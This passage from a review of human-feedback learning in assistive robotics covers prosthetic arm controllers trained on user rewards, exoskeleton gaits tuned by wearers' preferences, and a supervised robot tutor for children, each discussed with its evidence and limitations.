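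The system matched feedback to movements only crudely. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, and this learner takes 40 steps in that time. The system spread each reward over later steps, but by the published formula a reward of 0.5 shrinks to 0.005 after one step. It also passed credit back to earlier steps, but that credit shrank by 70% with each step. Most of the immediate credit therefore went to movements too recent for the trainer to have seen and judged. The slow task probably made this less harmful, because the arm was often still in the same posture when the key press arrived.

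The trainer also had an easier job than a real user would, because the muscle signals had been recorded beforehand and the trainer only had to judge the result.

### Controlling and judging at once

Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, had one healthy 28-year-old man both control and train a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in physical and simulated form. The robot's right elbow bent and straightened automatically, and a learning algorithm had to make the left elbow copy it. The algorithm received only the left elbow's angle and a signal from the man's forearm muscles, which he tensed or relaxed in time with the robot. He could also press keys to give feedback of +1 or −0.5.

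Human reward alone produced the least accurate movements. The researchers blame noisy feedback and possible errors in how they spread each reward over time. They also report that controlling the arm and judging it at the same time took a lot of attention. Combining human reward with a simple programmed reward appeared to work better than the programmed reward alone, but the study had only one participant, so this is weak evidence that human feedback helps.

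In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) repeated the task with 13 people and a simulated Nao. Each person did three runs in random order, supplying only muscle signals in one, only feedback in another, and both in a third. In the feedback-only run, a program supplied the muscle signals. Each run lasted about five minutes, and the learner always received a programmed reward too.

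Errors did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The arm learned about as well when people gave no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback helped. The programmed reward may have left little for people to add, because it gave a larger penalty the farther the elbow was from its target. Mathewson and Pilarski expect feedback to matter more when the programmed penalty is constant, but they base this on their earlier study of one man.

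The evidence about the effect of controlling and training the robot at the same time is also mixed. The study's abstract suggests that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the difference in total feedback was not statistically significant. The muscle signals weren't significantly worse either, although they seemed to vary more. With only 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants got less accurate results when they did both jobs, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both.

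Some people gave more than 400 feedback signals in a run, or over one per second, while others gave far fewer. Those who gave the most tended to end up with the most accurate arm. Their feedback may have helped, but they may also have been more attentive in general or had more good behaviour to reward.

When the target arm started to move, people adjusted their own muscles and gave less feedback. They resumed once the robot had settled. A learner trained this way gets much more feedback about holding still than about moving from one position to another. Someone reaching for a cup would probably also find it hard to give feedback while moving the arm. They would also need a way to send rewards that keeps their other hand free, since the participants used that hand for the keyboard.

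### Rating the movements of a paralysed arm

People can avoid having to control and train a device at the same time if they judge each movement after it ends. They might compare two attempts, as users of walking exoskeletons have done, or rate each one. Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, used ratings in research on functional electrical stimulation, which applies current to nerves and muscles to move a paralysed limb. The researchers want to help people paralysed below the neck by spinal cord injuries. A controller sets how strongly each muscle is stimulated, and the right pattern varies between people because of differences such as muscle spasms and stiff joints.

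Ten people without neurological impairments watched a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, three of them weakened by half to imitate wasting. After each two-second reach, they had four seconds to rate it from −2 to +2. Each person gave 2,500 ratings over five sessions of about an hour. The experiment did not involve paralysed people or electrical stimulation.

The learner added these ratings to an automated reward, which penalised muscle effort and distance from the target. For comparison, a program rated other learners' movements on the same scale, using rules about whether the hand stayed at the target and how far it overshot. The researchers tested the trained controllers and a conventional controller that couldn't adapt to the weakened muscles on 500 new reaches.

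| Average result | Rated by people | Rated by the program | Conventional controller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached the target and stayed there | 98.26% | 99.20% | 43.0% |
| Time taken to do so (seconds) | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Overshoot (cm) | 12.83 | 11.58 | 12.88 |

A controller trained by a person failed about nine times in 500 reaches, and one trained by the program failed about four times. The program's advantage was statistically significant on all three measures, but Jagodnik and colleagues consider it too small to matter much in practice.

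The test also favoured the program, because the program's ratings depended on nearly the same things the researchers measured. People could judge whatever they thought important, including whether a movement looked natural. The study didn't measure naturalness, so it may have missed the main benefit of human ratings.

Here, controllers rated by people reached the target significantly more often by the end of training than controllers that received only the automated reward. This is better evidence for human feedback than the Nao experiments provide, but the raters had an easier job because they only had to watch.

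Each trainer rated the same 50 recorded movements ten times, which showed how consistent their ratings were. The more consistent trainers didn't train better controllers. With only ten trainers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that somewhat inconsistent ratings can still be useful.

Jagodnik and colleagues recommend first training a controller in simulation on ratings generated by a program, then having a paralysed person adjust it with their own ratings. They hadn't tested this sequence. A user who is paralysed below the neck would also need a way to send ratings without clicking a mouse by hand.

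### Letting the other arm demonstrate

In Vasan's system, the user demonstrates the desired movement instead of judging the robotic arm's movements. The system is designed for people who have lost one arm above the elbow. The user bends and straightens a robotic elbow with the muscles of the upper arm, while a glove on the intact hand records how the robotic wrist and hand should move. An actor-critic learner then trains on these recordings. Its reward at each step is the negative of the difference between a joint's actual and demonstrated angles, so an error of 0.2 radians gives a reward of −0.2.

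The learner therefore gets a reward at every step without the user having to give one. The user doesn't have to be there, and Vasan suggests that a prosthesis could practise overnight. But someone without an intact arm can't give the demonstration, although a therapist might do it for them.

With three able-bodied people, a physical robot arm learned to follow the demonstrated movements for most of the test. With one man who had an above-elbow amputation, the learner could rotate the wrist and open and close the hand, but it didn't learn to bend the wrist. Vasan thinks this may be because the man's wrist movements had no regular rhythm. Every session covered a short, repeated sequence of movements, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work in daily life.

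### What has happened since

Freitag and colleagues get rewards from a game similar to *Guitar Hero*, so the user only has to play. The screen shows which fingers the player should bend or straighten, and a program compares this with the movement that the controller infers from the player's muscles. The reward is +1 for a correct movement, −1 for a wrong one and zero for correctly recognised rest.

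Fifteen able-bodied people played eight rounds, and the controller learned from each round before the next began. They then played once more with the original controller, so the researchers could separate the controller's learning from the players' own improvement. The original controller identified the exact movement 36% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained one. In a test outside the game, accuracy rose from 43% to 60%, although one person's controller got worse.

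The method depends on knowing what the player is trying to do, which is possible during a song but not during everyday tasks in a kitchen. Freitag and colleagues left tests with amputees for later work.

Betthauser, Greene and Dhawan (2024), in *Online Adaptation for Myographic Control of Natural Dexterous Hand and Finger Movements*, also avoid a fixed training routine. Their program adapts while people move their hands however they like. They tested it with nine people without amputations.

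Participants in these studies rarely resembled the people the technology is for:

| Study | Participants | Arm | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilarski and colleagues | One able-bodied person's recorded muscle signals | Simulated | A human trainer, or a formula |
| Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) | One able-bodied man | Physical and simulated robot | The man, a formula, or both |
| Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) | 13 people, limb status not reported | Simulated robot | A formula, with or without the participant's feedback |
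| Jagodnik and colleagues | Ten people without neurological impairments | Simulated | A formula plus the participant's ratings |
| Vasan | Three able-bodied people and one with an above-elbow amputation | Physical robot | Difference from a demonstration |
| Freitag and colleagues | 15 able-bodied people | None, only a game | The game |

Two recent projects make the hand more independent by training it to imitate human demonstrations. The hand in *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a wrist camera and its own sensors, without muscle signals, to determine when and how to grasp. Its designers have tested it only for limb loss below the elbow and for picking up and placing objects with one hand.

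*Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) tests a way to give some control back to the user, who can start or stop a grasp with a deliberate arm movement detected by a motion sensor. Fourteen able-bodied people and one person born with a limb difference tried it, and the researchers report reliable detection and strong acceptance. The gestures are commands for the current grasp and, unlike rewards, do not change how the hand behaves in future.

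No one appears to have published an example of a fitted prosthesis that learns from its wearer's rewards, though a company or clinic could be testing one. The existing studies also don't show whether a person could keep giving useful rewards over weeks of ordinary use, since the longest human training described here was five one-hour sessions of watching a simulated arm.

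## Walking exoskeletons tuned by the wearer's preferences

Walking exoskeletons are powered frames worn on the legs. Wearers usually don't have to control and train the device at the same time, because they walk first and judge afterwards. They also feel the movement they are judging, unlike the people who compared video clips of simulated robots.

Much of this research uses Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft makes for people whose legs are paralysed. It has twelve motorised joints, with three at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle. Atalante balances without crutches, whereas many other exoskeletons require them or walk at only about 0.05 metres per second. Atalante's designers describe each walking pattern, or gait, by parameters such as step length and duration.

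### Comfort instead of energy use

Engineers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer spends on walking. This works when the wearer's own muscles do much of the work, but the Atalante exoskeleton moves the legs itself. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured wearers' energy use and found that it was unrelated to which gaits they preferred.

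The researchers chose comfort as the goal instead. No sensor measures comfort, and they knew of no established rule connecting it to gait parameters, so they asked the wearers.

### CoSpar: try a gait and compare it with the last one

The researchers' algorithm, CoSpar, repeats these steps:

1. It keeps an estimate of how much the wearer would like each available gait, and of how uncertain that estimate is.
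2. It draws a random set of ratings that fits the estimate, and selects the gait with the highest rating in that set.
3. The wearer walks with this gait for as long as they need to form an opinion.
4. The wearer reports whether it was better or worse than the previous gait, or that they have no preference.
5. The wearer can suggest a change, such as longer steps.
6. CoSpar updates its estimate and selects another gait.

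The random draw in the second step lets CoSpar try gaits it has little feedback on. Suppose it rates 13 cm steps at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 17 cm steps at 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If it draws the two ratings independently, the longer steps will get the higher rating about 40% of the time. As CoSpar gets more feedback on the longer steps, the standard deviation of their rating shrinks, and it stops choosing them unless the wearer likes them.

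The update allows for mistaken answers. Suppose a wearer is equally likely to prefer long or short steps, and in either case answers correctly 80% of the time. After one answer in favour of long steps, the probability that the wearer prefers them is 80%, and after two it is 94%. If the third answer favours short steps, the probability falls back to 80%. CoSpar does a similar calculation for all the gaits together, using a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry. It also assumes that similar gaits feel similar, so an answer about 13 cm steps changes its estimate for 14 cm steps too.

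CoSpar records a wearer's suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried. But the wearer hasn't walked with the suggested gait and may dislike it, so the researchers can give suggestions less weight than comparisons. Suggestions sped up learning in every simulation they ran. However, the simulated suggestions came from the function the algorithm was meant to maximise, so they were probably better than a real wearer's would be.

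### One wearer's three experiments

Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar by choosing a step length from 15 options, evenly spaced from 8 to 18 cm. Each person did 20 trials and could ask for steps that were 1 or 2 cm longer or shorter.

One of them, Subject 1, also took part in two further experiments. Subject 1's first few trials might have gone as follows, with real settings but invented answers. CoSpar starts with 10 cm steps and Subject 1 asks for longer ones, so CoSpar records that 12 cm is better than 10 cm. It then tries 13 cm, which Subject 1 prefers to 10 cm. The estimates for all the longer steps rise, and CoSpar tries 16 cm. Subject 1 likes this less than 13 cm and asks for slightly shorter steps, so CoSpar records that 15 cm is better than 16 cm. The best length now probably lies between 12 and 15 cm, and CoSpar concentrates its next trials there.

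In the real experiment, CoSpar had narrowed each person's preferred step length to a fairly small range after five trials. After all 20, the researchers selected the gaits with the highest, middle and lowest estimated ratings. Each person walked with the three gaits in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched CoSpar's.

Subject 1 then repeated the procedure with two parameters at a time. One experiment varied step length and step duration, with ten durations from 0.85 to 1.15 seconds. The other varied step length and step width, with six widths from 25 to 30 cm. Subject 1 preferred longer steps, and the blind rankings again agreed with CoSpar's estimates.

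A random ranking of three gaits has a one in six chance of being right, so five correct rankings are very unlikely to be luck. But the test was easy, because the three gaits came from the top, middle and bottom of the estimated ratings. It shows that CoSpar could distinguish good gaits from bad ones, but not that its top-rated gait was better than the gaits most similar to it.

### LineCoSpar: six parameters, one line at a time

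CoSpar has to update its estimate for every available gait after each trial. With six parameters and ten values for each, that would be a million estimates, far too many to update while someone waits in the exoskeleton.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with the LineCoSpar algorithm in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. Before each trial, LineCoSpar takes the gait it estimates the wearer likes most so far and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might make the steps longer, slightly wider and a little slower together. LineCoSpar considers only evenly spaced gaits on this line and gaits the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten gaits on the line, it would rate at most 68 gaits at the thirtieth trial. The next line runs in a new direction, so over many trials the search can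 reach any combination of parameters.

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton tried LineCoSpar. It adjusted step length, duration and width, the maximum height of the foot, and how far the pelvis tilted sideways (roll) and forwards (pitch). Each person did 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then had each person compare the gait LineCoSpar rated highest with four random ones, without telling them that a test had begun.

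| Wearer | Height (m) | Step length of favourite gait (cm) | Step duration (seconds) | Times preferred to a random gait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.85 | 8.4 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 13.6 | 1.04 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 13.7 | 0.92 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 12.7 | 0.99 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 16.1 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 | 17.7 | 1.11 | 4 of 4 |

The favourite gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons, while a random choice would win about 12. This is good evidence that LineCoSpar usually found a gait better than an arbitrary one, but it clearly failed for wearer 4. A person's height would not have helped much to predict their favourite gait, since the two tallest people ended up with the shortest steps. But their results were the least reliable, so some of that pattern may be error.

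Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict people's choices from the forces and movements of walking. They fitted the formula to five wearers at a time and tested it on the sixth. It predicted only 12.5% of wearer 5's choices, but between 62.5% and 100% for each of the other wearers. A different formula predicted all of wearer 5's choices. It favours gaits that keep the centre of pressure under the feet close to the body's centre of mass. A designer who used the first formula to optimise comfort would have given wearer 5 almost exactly the gaits they disliked.

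### ROIAL: mapping preferences without the worst gaits

CoSpar and LineCoSpar run most of their trials near the wearer's favourite gait, so they learn little about other gaits. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to learn how a person felt about the whole range of gaits, which could help designers understand why some are comfortable. But exploring the whole range would repeatedly put people through gaits that feel unsafe.

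ROIAL therefore asks the wearer to compare each gait with the last one and to label it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" means the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it, and "bad" means they disliked it but did not feel unsafe.

The algorithm tries to avoid gaits that would get the lowest label. It considers a gait only if

estimated rating + λ × uncertainty > threshold

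where the threshold separates "very bad" from "bad", and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the algorithm is. In the experiment λ was 0.45. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a gait has an estimated rating of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.6. The left side is 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.07, so ROIAL may try this gait even though it will probably feel very bad. If similar gaits then reduce the uncertainty to 0.3 without changing the estimate, the left side falls to about 0.94 and ROIAL avoids it.

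Algorithms for dangerous settings use a negative λ, which rules out a gait until there is strong evidence that it is safe. Li and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because an occasional unpleasant gait is tolerable. ROIAL chooses a gait that passes the rule and for which the wearer's answer is unpredictable but likely to be easy to give.

Three people without disabilities tested ROIAL on a set of 1,750 gaits that differed in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Each person did 30 training trials, which covered less than 2% of the gaits, and then 10 test trials without being told that the test had started. Most of ROIAL's predicted labels were within one category of the label the person gave.

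That is a weak result for a scale with four labels. Predicting "neutral" for every gait would be within one category of the wearer's answer unless that answer was "very bad". The researchers also left out gaits that they expected to be very bad, to protect the wearers, so the test could not show how many acceptable gaits ROIAL had wrongly ruled out.

All three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and pelvis roll seemed to matter most to the two experienced users, while pelvis pitch seemed to matter most to the newcomer. Because there was only one newcomer, this could just be a difference between individuals rather than an effect of experience.

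### Trials with people who have paraplegia

The people in these experiments could walk without an exoskeleton. But *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) reports using preference learning with two people who have complete motor paraplegia, meaning they can't move their legs voluntarily.

In *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, Li (2026) describes trials with two such people. Each person spent two hours with ROIAL and then two hours with LineCoSpar. The parameters were step length, steps per minute and an offset of the body's centre of mass.

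The two people's preferences looked similar after the ROIAL sessions, but LineCoSpar then found different favourites. One person preferred 11 cm steps at 74 steps per minute with an offset of 0.5 cm, and the other preferred 13 cm steps at 80 per minute with no offset. (Li prints the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm, presumably meaning metres.) If each step carries the person forward by its full length, the speeds are about 0.14 and 0.17 metres per second.

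The trials showed that two people with paraplegia could use the method for several hours, but that is too few people to show how well it works for others. Able-bodied people's preferences may also be a poor guide, because many people with paraplegia have little or no feeling in their legs. They may judge a gait mainly by how it moves their trunk and affects their sense of balance.

### Faster learning for people who can walk

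Other exoskeletons add some force to a person's own walking. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, tested a 5 kg model that helps the hips bend and straighten. Eight healthy people first walked with it for ten minutes to get used to it. They then made 12 comparisons on a treadmill, with 20 seconds of walking for each option and 5 seconds without assistance in between. The comparisons took nine minutes of walking, not counting answering time.

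The options came from a set of 40 patterns of assistance, which differed in the strength and timing of the push. People preferred different patterns, but all of them wanted the push that straightens the hip to peak early. They also tended to choose patterns in which the motors worked against their movement less. A sensor may therefore be able to measure at least one part of what people like in this kind of device.

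To check the results, the researchers changed each person's favourite settings and asked them to compare the new version with the original. Most people consistently chose the original, but four of the eight did not when the change affected how quickly the force built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice how quickly the force builds up less if the strength and timing of its peak suit them.

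The learned reward was also just a weighted sum of a pattern's six features, so it could represent a preference for more force or for less, but not for a medium amount. The researchers acknowledge this assumption as a limitation, along with testing only one walking speed.

In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026), six healthy people judged 101 patterns of ankle assistance at each of three walking speeds. As the speed rose, their preferences shifted on average towards stronger and earlier assistance, so tuning an exoskeleton at a single speed may not be enough.

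Baek and colleagues' algorithm uses what a person liked at one speed to help predict what they will like at similar speeds. With five trials per speed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with those based on all 101 trials. An algorithm that learned each speed separately reached 0.64 and would have needed about eight trials per speed to do as well. These results come from recorded answers, so the researchers have not yet shown that the method gives people better assistance while they walk. Another project, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), uses preferences to tune a hip exoskeleton.

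### Are preferences more reliable than scores?

All three Atalante studies justify their method by claiming that people answer more reliably when comparing two options than when scoring each one. They cite evidence from other fields, mainly research on search engines and self-driving cars. None of them had wearers both score and compare the same gaits, then repeat both tasks to see which answers changed less.

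There is good reason to think that wearers compare gaits more reliably than they score them. To score consistently, a wearer has to remember how they scored all the earlier gaits, while a comparison requires them to remember only two. Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than preferences for this reason. They found a lot of noise in the labels but didn't measure it directly, and they planned a separate study to do so. Labels could still be worth collecting even if they are less reliable, because a choice among four labels can carry twice as much information as a choice between two gaits.

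Wearers' memory also limits the comparisons they can make. Tucker and colleagues found that wearers had difficulty remembering more than two trials, so wearers using CoSpar compared each gait only with the one before it. Ramella and colleagues kept their trials short to help wearers remember them and to prevent fatigue.

Fatigue may change what people want as well as how accurately they report it. In a second experiment by Baek and colleagues, six people lifted weights with a motorised elbow support. After 30 unassisted lifts, they tended to prefer stronger assistance that started earlier. However, the conditions with the most lifts always came last, so preferences may also have changed as people got used to the device.

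*The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), a pilot study with unimpaired people, provides more direct evidence that experience affects comfort. It compared personalised gaits with standard and random ones and found little difference in how people rated them. But people generally rated the last gait they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever gait it was.

This could mislead an algorithm that always compares a new gait with the previous one. A nervous beginner who relaxes a little with every trial may prefer each gait to the one before. The algorithm will then conclude that the latest gait is the best, even if the person would have liked the first just as much by then. Trying the final candidate gaits in random order, as CoSpar's three wearers did, protects well against this. A practice period like Ramella's should also help.

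The Atalante studies don't report a repeat test like the one Jagodnik and colleagues gave their trainers, so it is harder to tell how consistent wearers were from one occasion to the next. Baek and colleagues did check for contradictions. If someone preferred a setting they had given a lower label, they had to answer again until the two answers agreed, and the researchers kept only the final answers. This gives the algorithm cleaner data but removes evidence of how often people contradict themselves.

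### Safety came from the choice of gaits

The wearers could influence only which gait Atalante used next from a set that engineers had prepared. A program made each gait by searching for joint movements that would produce a stable, repeating walk in a mathematical model of the exoskeleton and its wearer, within physical limits. This search takes too long to run between trials, so the engineers ran it in advance, and CoSpar and LineCoSpar chose from the resulting library of gaits.

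The judgement of wearers can't replace this work. They can report that a gait felt unsteady only after walking with it, and a fall could injure them first. They also can't feel whether a motor is near its limit. ROIAL's rule for avoiding "very bad" gaits protects people mainly from discomfort and fear. Since the rule deliberately allows some of these gaits, it is safe only if the engineers have already removed any that could cause real harm.

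Choosing gaits from a library doesn't guarantee stable walking either. In a separate experiment, Tucker took three gaits the program had produced and tested them on an empty Atalante. Only one kept the exoskeleton walking stably. The calculation for that gait had also accounted for how errors grow when a foot hits the ground. Engineers therefore need to test gaits on the real machine before a person wears it.

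### Is a comfortable gait a healthy one?

Standing and walking can relieve pressure on the body and improve circulation in people with complete motor paraplegia, according to Tucker's poster *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Robotic Assistive Devices*. None of the preference experiments measured whether the wearer's favourite gait was healthier than the others. A comfortable gait might still help indirectly, because people are more likely to keep using a device they like.

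Comfort could also conflict with health. A person with little feeling in their legs might not notice that a gait strains a knee or rubs the skin. Someone in rehabilitation may need to work their muscles, but the tired people in the elbow experiment preferred more help. A therapist could remove harmful or overly easy settings from the library before the wearer starts choosing.

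## A robot tutor taught by its supervisor

When an adult trains a robot to tutor children, a child experiences the robot's mistakes, whereas people who tune an exoskeleton feel the results of their own choices. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested a method for such cases called SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies). The trainer supervises the robot and can stop any action before the robot carries it out.

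Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to tutoring children because it learns by making mistakes. A child who loses trust in a robot may not regain it, and simulated children are too unlike real ones for the robot to practise on. Some designers instead record a person operating the robot by remote control, and engineers later turn the recordings into a fixed policy. This spares the child the robot's early mistakes, but engineers must make any later changes to the policy. With SPARC, the robot learns during the session from the person operating it.

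### A proposal goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it

In the study, children aged 8 to 10 played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen. Ten animals lose energy over time, and the child has to drag each one to something it eats. A round ends when three animals have run out of energy. A Nao, the small humanoid robot that Mathewson and Pilarski also used, sits on the other side of the screen. It can move an animal closer to its food as a hint, draw attention to something on the screen, repeat the rules, congratulate the child or offer encouragement. It has 655 possible actions if each combination of animals and objects is counted separately.

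The supervisor sits out of the child's view with a tablet that shows the same game. At first she selects every robot action by teleoperation. Once the robot has some examples, it begins to propose actions on the tablet. She can confirm a proposal, cancel it or select a different action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay. She can therefore veto an action before it starts, unlike someone who corrects a robot by grabbing its arm in mid-movement.

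Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute with the 23rd child, near the end of training. The robot proposed eight actions. The supervisor confirmed two, replaced two with her own and answered the other four with "wait". One of her replacements moved a mouse next to some wheat. The child tried a few other animals first, then fed the mouse about six seconds after the supervisor chose that action.

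The designers intended the robot to take control gradually. As its proposals improved, the supervisor would need to select and cancel less, until she was mostly watching.

### Learning from selections and cancellations

The robot's state consisted of 210 numbers between 0 and 1, including each animal's energy, the distances between objects and how recently the child or the robot had touched something. With so many numbers, a learning algorithm can treat two situations as very different even when the same action is right for both.

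When SPARC's supervisor selects an action, she also marks the relevant features on the tablet, and the algorithm stores only those parts of the state, together with the action and a reward. Suppose she moves the mouse towards the wheat when the mouse's energy is 0.20 and its distance from the wheat is 0.80, and marks those two features. Later, the energy is 0.25 and the distance from the wheat is 0.70. The straight-line distance between the two situations is only 0.11. If the algorithm also compared the other 208 numbers, and each had changed by 0.3, the distance between the situations would be 4.3, and they would no longer appear similar.

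Twice a second, the algorithm looks up the most similar stored example for each action and uses it to predict a reward. It proposes the action with the highest predicted reward, if that reward is high enough. The algorithm stores a reward of +1 if the supervisor confirms the proposal and −1 if she cancels it. If she selects a different action, the algorithm learns from her selection and ignores the proposal.

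In the published flowchart, the supervisor either accepts a proposal, which earns +1, or refuses it, which earns −1, so a proposal she let pass without responding seems to have earned +1 too. Silence is more informative here than it was for Cobot because the supervisor sees each proposal and can object, but this is true only while she is watching.

A cancellation can be ambiguous too. In the logged minute, the robot proposed a congratulation 6.6 seconds into the round, just after a frog ate a fly. The supervisor answered "wait", then selected a congratulation herself 1.5 seconds later. She apparently objected to the timing, not the action. If "wait" counted as a refusal, the algorithm had to learn the difference from two nearly identical situations with opposite rewards. It could do this only because some of the 210 numbers fade with time after an event, such as the child's last touch.

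### Three groups of 25 children

The study took place in two primary schools in Plymouth, with 75 children in three groups of 25. The first group played with a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions. The second played with the supervised robot, which kept learning from one child to the next. The third played with an autonomous robot that used the finished policy, and a program replaced the supervisor and accepted every proposal after a short delay. Each child played four rounds and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and after the rounds.

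The autonomous sessions could start only after the supervised ones had finished, so the assignment of children to those two groups was not fully random. The passive sessions ran alongside both.

One person supervised all 25 training sessions. She was a psychology doctoral student with limited knowledge of machine learning, and the researchers told her neither their hypotheses nor how the algorithm worked. She first practised with two children, and the researchers then reset the algorithm. She later became an author of the study, though she had no part in its design. The training took a little over three hours of play in total.

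### How closely the robot matched its supervisor

The autonomous robot kept to the kinds of action its supervisor had used. For example, it almost never moved an animal away from unsuitable food, because she hadn't taught it to. But it used four of the five common kinds of action at different rates from the supervised robot. Senft and colleagues suspect the algorithm caused this difference, since a few stored examples can determine many of the robot's choices.

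Its timing was much closer. The researchers measured how long after the last feeding each action came, and compared the two robots using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The researchers treat values above 3 as strong evidence of a difference and values below a third as evidence against one. The factors for the five kinds of action ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. The robot had learned, for instance, to give congratulations and reminders of the rules at different moments.

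Senft and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse. A robot that congratulated children at the right moments but moved the wrong animals would score just as well. The comparison supports the claim that the robot learned when to help, but it provides much less evidence about whether the robot chose the right hint.

### More feeding, but no more learning

Both active robots changed how the children played. The researchers counted the different correct pairs of animal and food each child found in a round, and timed the round. The table gives the Bayes factors.

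| Comparison | Correct pairs found | Length of round |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised and passive | 512 | 118 |
| Autonomous and passive | 246 | 2.90 |
| Supervised and autonomous | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Children found more correct pairs with either active robot than with the passive one. They also kept the animals alive longer with the supervised robot, and probably with the autonomous one, although the evidence for the latter (2.90) fell just short of the researchers' threshold. An overall test of round length across the three groups was inconclusive. Many rounds ended at about 2.25 minutes, when unfed animals died together, which limited how much the groups could differ.

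Children learned something from the game, but the knowledge tests showed no measurable benefit from the robot's help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a child achieved. For example, a child who goes from 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 1 has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.80, or 0.125. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the Bayes factor was 0.15.

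The two results are compatible because the robot's hints directly affect the first measure. If the robot moves a mouse next to some wheat and the child completes the meal, the child has found a correct pair but may not remember it in a test.

Poor copying doesn't explain the missing benefit either, since children learned no more when the supervisor controlled the robot. SPARC taught the robot to act roughly as she did, but her actions weren't enough to raise test scores in this game. Senft and colleagues also point out that they compared the learned policy only with a passive robot. A simple hand-written policy, or even encouragement at random moments, might have improved the children's play as much.

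### Why the supervisor stayed busy

Senft and colleagues expected the supervisor to accept more of the robot's proposals over time, cancel fewer, and select fewer actions herself. None of the three counts showed a significant trend over the 25 children.

The supervisor nevertheless reported that her workload fell. According to her diary, during the first three sessions she concentrated on making the robot behave properly and cancelled nearly every proposal, including some she might have wanted. In the fourth she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth session she let it carry out many of its proposals, but noticed that she was skipping good ones out of habit. Eventually she found the robot easy to control and could type notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet, though she still tended to block valid proposals.

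The counts record how often she pressed something, but the effort she reported also depended on how hard each decision was. With practice, the same number of presses can take much less thought. That relief would come from her own learning as much as from the robot's. A comparison group with a robot that didn't learn could have separated the two effects, but the study had none.

Senft and colleagues mainly blame the steady number of inputs on the robot proposing actions too often, which sometimes left the supervisor too little time to judge them. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose she wants W actions a minute, and the robot proposes P, of which g are ones she wants. She lets those g go ahead, cancels the other P − g and selects the remaining W − g herself. Her inputs per minute are

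(P − g) + (W − g) = W + P − 2g

Without any proposals she would need W. Proposals therefore save her effort only if more than half of them are good. If she wants four actions and the robot proposes eight, three of them good, she needs six inputs instead of four. (This is a simplification. She can replace a proposal with a single input, and selecting an action takes longer than cancelling one.)

The logged minute is consistent with this. The supervisor made nine inputs and the robot performed five actions, which she could have selected herself with five inputs. A single minute may not be typical, though.

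In Senft's earlier experiments, which used a simulated environment or a second robot in place of a person, a robot that learned from its supervisor did reduce the supervisor's workload. Such partners are probably more predictable than the children in the schools, who sometimes waited on purpose or played frantically, so the right action should be easier to learn. A supervisor also risks little by letting a doubtful proposal through when no child is there to hear it. Whether a learning algorithm reduces the supervisor's work can therefore depend on how often it proposes something, how often it is right and how much a mistake would matter.

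The autonomous sessions suggest that the supervisor could have cancelled fewer of the robot's actions. Without her veto, the children played about as well and learned as much. But averages over 25 children could easily hide a few badly chosen remarks, and preventing those was part of her job.

The supervisor intervened about as often with the last child as with the first, and her diary suggests that she never fully trusted the robot. The robot became autonomous because the study's schedule moved on to the next group, not because she had gradually handed over control.

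### When nobody presses cancel

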